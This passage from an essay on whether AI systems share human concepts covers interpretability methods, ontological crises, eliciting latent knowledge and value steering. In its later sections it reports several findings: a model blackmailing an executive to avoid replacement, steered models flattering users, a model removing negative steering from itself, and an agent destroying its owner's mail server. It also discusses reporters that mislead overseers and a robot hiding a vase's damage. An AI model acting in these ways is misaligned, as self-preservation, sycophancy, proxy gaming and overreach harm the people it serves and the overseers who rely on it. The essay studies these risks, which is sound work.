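The second and third assumptions show most easily why the theorem holds. Since no two inputs share their activations, the activations identify the input. The map can therefore, in effect, look up the input and return the value the algorithm's variable would have. When the researcher swaps that value, the map can convert the result into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. A network that never computed L would still pass the test for L, because the map would compute it instead.

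The theorem is about what exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps to test what researchers would find in practice. On the task with two pairs, linear maps matched the algorithm less well at the network's third layer than at its earlier ones, as previous researchers had reported. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect at every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network computed L and R disappeared. The most complex maps reached more than 80 per cent accuracy even on a network with random weights, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between two answers.

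They then tested language models from the Pythia family on a task in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm for this task needs one intermediate variable, the order in which the names occur. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models. Those models could not do the task, so they did not meet the theorem's fifth assumption, but they still appeared to carry out the algorithm.

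Two results limit this problem. An algorithm that only copied its first input matched the small network no better than chance, even with non-linear maps, perhaps because the maps were too small. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names also failed on sentences with other names. A perfect map can exist but be hard to learn, and a learned map may work only on cases like those it was trained on.

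### How far the comparison with conceptual schemes goes

An alignment map resembles the translation manual in Quine's "gavagai" example. The theorem seems to confirm Körner's point that one can examine a conceptual scheme only by using a conceptual scheme. The researcher's algorithm already contains the variables the researcher expects, and with a sufficiently flexible map the researcher will find them.

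Körner's philosopher could compare a scheme only with experience that someone had already sorted, but a researcher can change a network's activations and see how its behavior changes. The researcher can also repeat the analysis on a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing, and restrict the maps the analysis allows so that some matches are impossible.

These steps make a difference when used together. The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied learned to supply the right name around training step 3,000. The most complex maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, including step zero, before any training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success rose roughly in line with the model's own. The linear match is better evidence than the complex one because it developed along with the ability it is supposed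 to explain.

Sutter and colleagues were inclined to conclude that the model stores the variable linearly, but admitted they could not justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task. Restricting the maps also assumes something about how networks store information, and other researchers have found concepts that networks store non-linearly. Researchers had the same dispute over probes and never settled how flexible a probe should be. Still, the assumption can be tested in a way that Körner's argument does not allow for, since some algorithms fail to match when the maps are linear.

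### Conditions for a unique answer

Several papers from 2026 ask when a network's activations have only one correct description. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts as hidden variables that produce the activations, and ask whether two different sets of concepts could produce the same ones. Suppose the activations are z = Gc, where c lists the strengths of the concepts and each column of G is one concept's direction. If no more than s concepts are active at once, the concepts are unique, apart from their names and units, provided that

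- the data cover every combination of s concepts, in all proportions, and
- any 2s of the directions are independent, so that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others.

The number is 2s because two descriptions of s concepts each can involve up to 2s directions. If two different descriptions gave the same activations, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of these directions that sums to zero, which is impossible if the directions are independent. The coloured shapes violate this condition if "blue square" has its own direction equal to the sum of "blue" and "square". If blue is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1), the activations (1, 1) could then mean either the single concept "blue square" or the pair "blue" and "square".

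Sparse autoencoders usually don't enforce the condition on directions, so uniqueness isn't guaranteed, although researchers can check afterwards whether a finished dictionary meets the condition. A classic theorem also guarantees uniqueness if the concepts vary independently, at most one of them follows a bell curve, and the activations mix them linearly without losing information. Independence is a better assumption for mixed recordings of several speakers than for household concepts, since vases and flowers tend to appear together. Both results also assume unlimited data.

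Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, draw predictions from a similar starting point. They suppose that a model represents each text as a sum of at most K directions from a fixed stock of *atoms*. If the texts are varied enough, no other dictionary of directions can describe them exactly with fewer than K entries per text, and a dictionary with fewer entries in total would need at least 2K for some texts. To illustrate the pressure towards atoms, they imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins one word for the two together. To mention a tree anywhere else, that person would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", and might as well have had separate words for tree and sidewalk from the start.

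The theory explains why dictionaries disagree even if there is a correct one. A dictionary too small to hold all the atoms recovers the most common ones, and a larger dictionary recovers more. Peng and colleagues tested this on two *embedding models*, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries in a small dictionary recur in all larger ones | About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger ones |
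| Dictionaries from different data share entries | 26 to 59 per cent shared, against at most 15 per cent for a standard method without sparsity |
| Large dictionaries contain both general and specific concepts | Recovery was best at the two largest sizes |

The third prediction is the most surprising, because earlier researchers had seen general entries vanish as dictionaries grew. In a dictionary of 512 entries, one entry for words beginning with "a" responded to 96 per cent of the words beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, it responded to only 24 per cent, because a separate entry for "ab" responded to many of them instead. In the largest dictionary, an entry for "a" responded to 95 per cent of the "ab" words, even though there was also an entry for "ab". The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more entries at once, so the limit on active entries may have been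 too tight.

On this account, Leask and colleagues' "Einstein" is a cluster that a larger or less restricted dictionary would break up. It is harder to tell whether Paulo and Belrose's findings fit the account. If the frequency of atoms falls off as the inverse square of their rank, the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. A dictionary 100 times larger is therefore guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many. Falling overlap between large dictionaries is compatible with the theory, but such a weak guarantee is also hard to refute.

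The guarantee proves too pessimistic in some simulations, but the theory still covers only models that meet its starting assumption. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the activations inside a language model as it writes. They also compared the largest dictionaries from the two embedding models and found that about 11,000 entries matched, or 8 per cent, rising to 27,000, or 21 per cent, under a looser standard. Since both models learned from human writing, one might have expected more matches if they used the same atoms.

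Sparse dictionaries are also better suited to finding concepts like "laptop" than to finding the basic categories those concepts presuppose. Peng and colleagues' main proof requires that, for any two atoms, each is absent from some texts where the other is present. "Vase" and "Wimbledon" meet this condition. A second proof allows a general atom, such as "pet", to be active whenever a more specific one, such as "dog", is active, but the general atoms must still meet the condition among themselves. A feature for "object" might be active on every input and so fail even this weaker test. The autoencoder could then absorb the feature into b₂, the constant it adds to everything, instead of giving it a dictionary entry. The category might also lie in how the network combines other features, for example in how it links a colour to one thing and not to its neighbour.

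### Which differences make no difference

A claim about what a network represents also depends on which changes count as mere changes of notation. Listing the same activations in a different order changes nothing of interest. But if any reversible function is allowed, the theorem on alignment maps implies that every algorithm for the task fits the network. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers have to state which changes they allow, because different changes preserve different properties. Rotating the activations preserves lengths. Rescaling them by a single factor alters lengths but preserves angles. Stretching them in one direction alters angles too, but points that lay in a plane still lie in one.

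A claim about a network's concepts should at least remain true under changes to its internal numbers that, because of how the network is built, cannot affect its outputs. A standard transformer calculates which words to relate by multiplying each number in a list called a query by the matching number in a list called a key, then adding the products. An engineer could double the first number in every query and halve the first number in every key without changing the network's outputs. But two keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, would become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which are about 127 degrees apart. A researcher who inferred from the right angle that the network treats two concepts as unrelated would be relying on an arbitrary choice of scale.

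Researchers also often treat a shift added to a model's activations and the weights a probe uses to read them as the same "direction". Both are lists with the same number of entries, but they change differently when the units change. Suppose one activation records a length, and someone switches it from metres to centimetres, so that 2 becomes 200. Moving the length by a given amount now requires adding a number 100 times larger, while reading it as before requires a probe weight 100 times smaller. Yao and colleagues also point out that not every concept has a single direction. Some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, so a search for one direction that stands for "later" would miss the circle.

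Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are as real as its other properties, but they argue that these angles belong to that network and its training run. Anyone who makes a broader claim, they argue, has to show that the angles recur with other random starts. Paulo and Belrose have already shown that much of what sparse autoencoders find does not recur across random starts, even when the autoencoders are trained on the same network.

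### What would count as a discovery

Researchers can sometimes look for a shared algorithm without proposing one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare two networks by making variants of each that should still use the same algorithm, for example by altering only components that do not affect the task. In each of n rounds, they check whether network A's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of network B, and then do the same for B. If the original is closer to its own variant in s of these 2n comparisons, the score is

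1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the variant wins only half the time, then s = n and the score is 1, because nothing distinguishes a variant from the other network. If the variant always wins, the score is 0.

The method worked well on a task where Sun and Toneva knew which algorithm each network used. They built six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four that sorted the numbers and two that counted them, and trained 100 networks to use each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. But in language models, someone must first identify which components matter for the task. The method also treats linear changes as making no difference, and it can show that two networks work alike without showing what they have in common.

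To find a category rather than a resemblance, a researcher needs rival descriptions that make different predictions. Suppose a network is shown a simulated house and predicts what a camera will show next. It could do this by storing each container's position and colour, or by storing the colour at each place. If a blue vase stands on the hall table, both algorithms make the same predictions. The researcher now replaces the part of the activations that supposedly holds the vase's position with the corresponding part from a run in which the vase stood on the windowsill. If the network uses the object-based algorithm, the blue should move from the table to the windowsill. The place-based algorithm has no single variable with that effect, but if the network uses it, the researcher should be able to change the colour at the table without changing anything else.

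The researcher should run both tests with the same limited family of maps, fixed beforehand, and use containers and colours that played no part in training the maps. If the object-based swaps succeed on these new cases, the place-based ones do worse, untrained copies of the network fail, and the result recurs in networks with other random starts, the researcher can reasonably claim to have discovered the category of object in the network rather than imposed it. The evidence would still depend on the choice of maps, as every measurement depends on the choice of instrument, but the tests could have come out differently. Existing results usually meet only part of this standard. Michael and colleagues found a distinction that nobody had labelled, and Peng and colleagues found entries that persist, but neither group changed the activations to test whether the models relied on what it had found.

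If both algorithms passed equally well, the researcher would know that the network predicts correctly, but not which categories it uses. If both failed, the network might be using variables that nobody has thought of. Sun and Toneva's method could then help show whether a second network works the same way, even before anyone could describe what the two networks share.

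## What matching categories would do for stating human values

Suppose the household robot passed such tests, and researchers were satisfied that it represented the vase as a lasting object with properties. Its owner might hope that this would make the vase safer, but that hope depends on four premises.

1. *Representation*: a capable model represents the things people care about, because it needs them to predict the world and the people in it.
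2. *Access*: researchers can find that representation in the model's activations.
3. *Agreement*: the representation sorts cases as people would, even the unusual cases that a system reaches when it searches hard for the best way to meet a goal.
4. *Pursuit*: training can make the system aim at whatever the representation stands for.

If all four are true, developers don't have to define "intact" or "good" for a machine, because they can point to a concept it already has. But the argument fails if any one of them is false. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent.

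### Goals that outlive their objects

The argument grew out of several attempts to explain why goals are hard to state. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose programmers define its goal in terms of the things in its model of the world. If the agent later adopts a better model, the new model may not include those things. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model may not include them at all. The agent then has no way to tell which states of the world meet its goal. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*.

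The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the region, not the readings, which the agent might learn to manipulate. He instead looked for a way to translate the old goal into the new model.

His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's method searches for a map φ, where φ(i | j) is the probability that new cell j corresponds to old cell i, and for a second map in the other direction. A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. If the agent translates its position into the other model, predicts the effect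 of a step there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as if it had predicted the step directly. The value of a new cell is then

U_new(j) = Σ φ(i | j) · U_old(i).

| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
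| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's own goal, the method gives the intuitive answer that the agent should still go to the right end. The last column applies his map to another goal, and the middle cell gets half credit. If the programmers chose the second cell as the goal because it was next to a door, that half credit is wrong, and no one could tell that from the structure of the two models.

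De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes the agent's sensors and movements stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. It also relies on the old and new models having similar structures, so it would work best where the two already share most of their categories.

The temperature example may be less worrying than it looks. The programmers' mistake was to define the goal in terms of atoms. The theorem on natural latents implies that a new model that explains the same large-scale measurements must still contain enough information to work out the temperature, whether or not it represents atoms.

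### Caring about what nobody observes

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* traces the difficulty to the nature of human values. People mostly care about latent variables in their own picture of the world, such as whether a vase is whole or a stranger is happy, rather than what they see and hear. They also care about the actual state of these things. For example, someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago can want that friend to be living happily, even with no prospect of finding out.

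Let Z stand for these hidden variables and u(Z) for how good they make the world. An ideally rational person chooses the action a with the highest expected value,

E[u(Z) | a],

and works out this expectation from a personal model of the world. An AI system that observes the person's choices, or asks for the person's opinion, learns about the estimate and not about u(Z) itself.

Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds include a genocide in an obscure country. People who see no sign of it rank those worlds as highly as peaceful ones, and give low ranks only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news. The system may infer that people want mass killings kept out of the news. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* concludes that a system trained only on human feedback will treat suffering as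 acceptable if people can't see it.

Asking people to rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures would not help much, because people cannot foresee everything an action will lead to. They may also lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a medieval farmer would have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering. Behaviour does not reveal everything people value either. Most people, for example, care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting the rest of people's values from the limited sample that their behaviour reveals.

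A system that uses the human picture of the world inherits human mistakes and predicts badly, but a better picture may not include the variables that people care about. Wentworth's extreme case is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An accurate model has no ghosts, so it cannot represent a world in which this wish comes true. By contrast, any learner, even an alien, could examine one tree and learn something about the next. Human and machine concepts are thus most likely to match where the human concept picks out something real. Even then, developers have to make the machine's goal refer to the matching concept and not to people's opinions about it.

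### Two ways to answer a question

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this into a concrete task. It describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search selects the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. That sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the network must represent the swap or tampering in some form. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the network's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

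Training could produce either of two reporters.

- The *direct translator* converts the network's picture of the world into human terms. If the network records what is at each position (x, y, z), the translator finds the position that contains the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* ignores most of what the network represents. It takes the actions and the predicted video and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

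The translator and the simulator give identical answers on the training cases. But when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, and each is asked whether the diamond is there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel a training case, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues went through a series of remedies and described a case in which each would fail. If experts with better tools label the data, for instance, training may produce a simulator of those experts. Penalising complicated reporters is more promising, and it is here that shared categories would help most. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. If the simulator takes C_H units of information to specify and the translator takes C_T, such a penalty favours the translator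 as long as

C_T < C_H.

C_H depends only on people, while C_T grows as the network's picture of the world becomes less like the human one, such as when it represents atoms or fields where people think of solid bodies. If the network used human categories, the dictionary would be short, so the penalty would be more likely to select the reporter that answers truthfully.

None of the penalties that Christiano and colleagues examined works in every case they could think of. They rejected a method if they could describe any consistent case in which it failed, however unlikely, so their results leave open how often real training would produce a human simulator. They doubted that a network would replace everyday physics entirely, and worried more about a network that did part of its computation in messy ways that match no human idea at any level.

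### A vase made of patches

The same difficulty arises for a household robot whose model contains only small patches of surface and their motions. It could predict quite well, since it would know which patches tend to move together, but it would have no variable for the vase. Its developers would have to teach it what "intact" means in terms of patches. If they labeled a few thousand recordings of whole and shattered vases, training could settle on either of these translations.

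- *Rigid*: all the patches that made up the vase at noon are still the same distance from one another. If pᵢ(t) is the position of patch i at time t, then |pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)| = |pᵢ(noon) − pⱼ(noon)| for every pair of patches.
- *Front view*: the patches that face the room are arranged like those of a whole vase.

| What happens | Rigid | Front view | Owner's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase stays where it is | Intact | Intact | Intact |
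| Someone moves it to a shelf | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| It shatters on the floor | Not intact | Not intact | Not intact |
| The back breaks off, and the robot turns that side to the wall | Not intact | Intact | Not intact |
| The robot throws the pieces away and puts out an identical vase | Not intact | Intact | Not intact |
| A hairline crack appears, but nothing moves | Intact | Intact | Not intact |

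The recordings contain only cases like the first three, so they fit both translations perfectly. On an ordinary evening, nobody could tell which translation the robot had learned.

The translations lead to different actions when the robot looks for the way to comply that uses the least battery power. Suppose putting the vase in a cupboard uses 10 units. Leaving it on the table uses none, but there is a 5 per cent chance that a guest will knock it over and break off the back, and turning the remains to face the room would use 20 units. Under the front-view translation, leaving the vase out uses an expected 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit, so the robot leaves it out. Under the rigid translation, a broken vase is a failure that no turning can repair, so the robot puts it in the cupboard. If the owner usually judges the vase from the sofa, their feedback will fit the front-view translation better than the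 rigid one.

Having the category of object would help with part of this. A robot that tracked the vase as a single thing would not need a list of patches, and it would have a reason to treat the replacement as a different vase. But "looks whole from the room" is as easy to define for an object as for patches, so a robot with human categories could make that mistake too. It could also overlook the crack. People count a crack as damage because the vase may leak and because it upsets the owner, and both reasons depend on what vases are for.

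### Good and bad inside language models

Language models learn from text in which people constantly discuss what they care about, so they are the most likely place to find a representation of it. To look for one, researchers commonly take one group of texts that involve a concept and another group that do not, and subtract the average activations of the second from those of the first:

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋).

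They can then *steer* the model by adding a multiple α of this direction v to its activations h while it runs, giving h′ = h + αv. Evidence that the direction corresponds to a concept comes from applying it to new texts and from the effects of steering. The subtraction alone is not evidence, because any two groups of texts will yield some direction.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used this method to look for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models. They built the directions from short scenarios and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven models that had learned only to predict text, each of the five directions separated the posts to some degree, so the models must have picked up these distinctions before anyone trained them to behave well. Steering changed the models'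 answers to a moral questionnaire in proportion to its strength in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern.

The separation was often slight. Yu and colleagues report scores as low as 0.55 on a measure called AUC, which means that a direction ranks a post about the relevant concern above a comparison post 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also regard the five directions as support for the theory that morality has several distinct foundations and does not reduce to harm, but the method would have produced five directions in any case, because they chose the five concerns in advance and built a direction for each. As with sparse autoencoders, there may be other usable descriptions of the activations.

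A broader contrast between good and bad is easier to find. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) extracted a direction for good news from three small models and tested it on 50 neutral prompts. Adding the direction made the models' responses more positive on average. Subtracting it made them more negative for 70, 82 and 84 per cent of the prompts.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, and extracted directions for 171 emotion words from stories the model had written. The main dimension along which these directions differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The directions also affected the model's choices between activities. Adding the "blissful" direction at the words that named an activity raised that activity's Elo rating by an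 average of 212 points, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time over some alternative would then be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

These studies make Representation plausible for models that learn from human text, and they give Access some support. But a direction for what is pleasant differs from one for what people care about. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm", it flattered users more. In one test, a user believed that their paintings foretold disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested that they were noticing coincidences. When steered towards "loving", it told them that they might have extraordinary intuition and should paint more hopeful scenes.

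In another test, the model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. It did so 72 per cent of the time when researchers steered it towards "desperate", and never when they steered it towards "calm". Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so a single scale from good to bad cannot account for the behaviour. Developers who wanted to use a model's features to identify human values would need something more specific than good feeling, and nobody has yet shown which features would work.

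### Apples, toasters and rare cases

A representation can match human judgment in every case that researchers try and still fail Agreement. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of image classifiers. A standard classifier agrees with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but a search for small pixel changes can produce a picture that people still see as an apple and the classifier confidently labels a toaster. The classifier's score depends on many thousands of pixel values, so shifting each one slightly in the right direction can combine many negligible effects into a large one. Even a search for the most apple-like picture possible, which isn't aimed at an error, ends up with images on which people and the classifier disagree.

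Testing on ordinary cases gives little protection. Suppose the robot's concept of "intact" differs from its owner's for one plan in a million. If the developers test 10,000 plans at random, they have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a disagreement. If the robot searches through ten million plans, it will find about ten on which the concepts differ. Plans that only seem to protect the vase often take less effort than plans that do, so the search may well select one of those ten.

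Changing how a machine learns can narrow the gap between its concepts and human ones. To change the label that Fort and colleagues' multi-resolution classifiers gave a picture, the search had to alter the picture in ways that people could recognise. It turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes. Developers can therefore measure and improve agreement under pressure, at least for pictures.

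*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises the same worry about the concept of good. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, another earlier Anthropic model, acquired a general concept of goodness in training. If any capable learner would arrive at that concept, it should hold up when a system relies on it heavily. If it overlaps with ours only because of how people trained the model, strong optimisation may lead the system to cases where the two differ. The essay leaves open which of these is true. It is also harder to check whether a system shares our concept of good than whether it shares our concept of an apple. A person can see at a glance that a picture shows no toaster, but people disagree about what is good in unfamiliar cases. The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment illustrates how two groups can use "ought" in the same way and still apply it to different acts.

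### From representing to pursuing

A system can represent human values without sharing them, as the paperclip agent might. Pursuit therefore requires a link between what the system represents as good and what it chooses.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found such a link and traced when it appeared. They asked a model to write short passages about its visits to two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". They then had the model process the finished text again, steering it along a direction for pleasant or unpleasant states only during the passages about one zone. With the steering switched off, they asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was the same in every condition, so only the stored results of the model's earlier processing could affect its choice. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model favour the steered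 zone and negative steering made it favour the other. The effect reversed when they asked which zone to avoid.

The effect was nearly the same size regardless of whose visit the passages described. When they described a woman called Maya, steering them changed the model's own choice by 0.99 to 1.08 times as much in the three models tested. It also changed the model's predictions about a third person who had never been to either zone. The models apparently treated the pleasantness as a property of the zone that would matter to anyone. This is closer to an evaluative concept than a bare preference is, although the models' predictions that a newcomer would share it may have been wrong.

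Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B, one of the five models, from successive stages of training. The direction for pleasant and unpleasant states was nearly the same throughout, but it had hardly any effect on choice in the version that had only learned to predict text. The effect appeared mainly during *direct preference optimisation*, in which developers train a model on pairs of answers with the better one marked. This supports Pursuit in an important respect, because it shows that training can attach choice to a representation the model already has. But the representation here was a general sense of pleasantness, and the model was choosing between empty labels.

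Training can weaken such links as well as strengthen them. Yu and colleagues compared models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. In the Qwen models, the effect of moral directions on questionnaire answers fell by a factor of two to four. In the smaller Llama model, the effect more than tripled, from 0.41 to 1.42 on their scale.

A model's answers may also be a poor guide to what it does. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tested four models on the same conflicts between values, once as multiple-choice questions and once as tasks in a simulated environment. The models showed very different priorities in the two formats. Developers who checked a robot's values by asking it about vases might therefore learn little about how it would handle them.

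Training may also make a system pursue the representation instead of what it stands for. If developers reward a robot whenever its "vase intact" feature is active, it could earn the reward by keeping the feature active after the vase has broken. Berg and Kaiser tested whether OLMo would interfere with its own states in a comparable way by giving it tools to apply or remove steering. It removed strongly negative steering on about 35 per cent of turns, compared with about 7 per cent for steering in random directions. It showed no clear tendency to seek out positive steering, which it did in 13.5 per cent of conversations after exposure to it and 10 per cent without. The model therefore changed its own internal states when it had the means, at least to end a negative one.

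### Whether shared concepts must come first

Rane and colleagues argue from a familiar finding about children that shared concepts must come before shared values. A young child who watches an adult pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believes that the tall glass holds more. The child and the adult may both want everyone to have an equal share, and still disagree about what is fair, because the child lacks the concept of volume. Their more serious example is a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, which they explain by saying that the car had no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

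The juice example also suggests how people manage without shared concepts. If the adult uses two identical glasses, the child will accept that the shares are equal, even though the adult and child have different ideas of what makes them equal. They disagree again only when someone uses a differently shaped glass. A shared concept therefore matters more the further new cases depart from the ones people have arranged or checked. Both examples concern ordinary concepts rather than basic categories. The child already thinks in terms of objects, properties and an order of events, and prefers more juice to less.

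Wentworth thinks it very likely that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He is less certain about human values themselves, because they can differ so much between cultures. If he is right, a robot that learned about the world in its own way would probably have concepts close to "vase", "guest" and "broken", but its developers would still have to teach it how much a broken vase matters compared with an offended guest.

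Some people may doubt that matching ontologies is necessary. Parents, employers and customers give instructions every day without examining the other person's categories, and they correct misunderstandings as they arise. A language model can already explain that a cracked vase is not intact and that hiding the crack would be cheating. The follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* notes that Wentworth's framing assumes developers want a system to learn human values, which is not the aim of every approach. A robot that carried out small tasks, asked when it was unsure and stopped when told to would need to agree with its owner about much less.

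In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent mishandled an instruction given in ordinary language. Someone other than its owner asked it to keep a secret. The agent could have asked that person to change a password, but it destroyed its own mail server, which left its owner unable to use the server either. The incident is evidence against relying on instructions alone. It is weaker evidence that matching categories would help, because nothing suggests that the agent lacked the concept of a server or a secret. It failed to foresee how its action would affect its owner, and it gave one person's request too much weight.

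Human feedback could correct mistakes of that kind, since the owner would soon notice the missing mail. It works less well when people cannot tell a good result from one that only looks good, because they then reward both equally. An owner who suspects the robot of hiding a vase's broken side against the wall can look at the back. When nobody can check a plan this way, people would have to rely on the system's own account of what it expects to happen, which is useful only if someone can translate it correctly into human terms.
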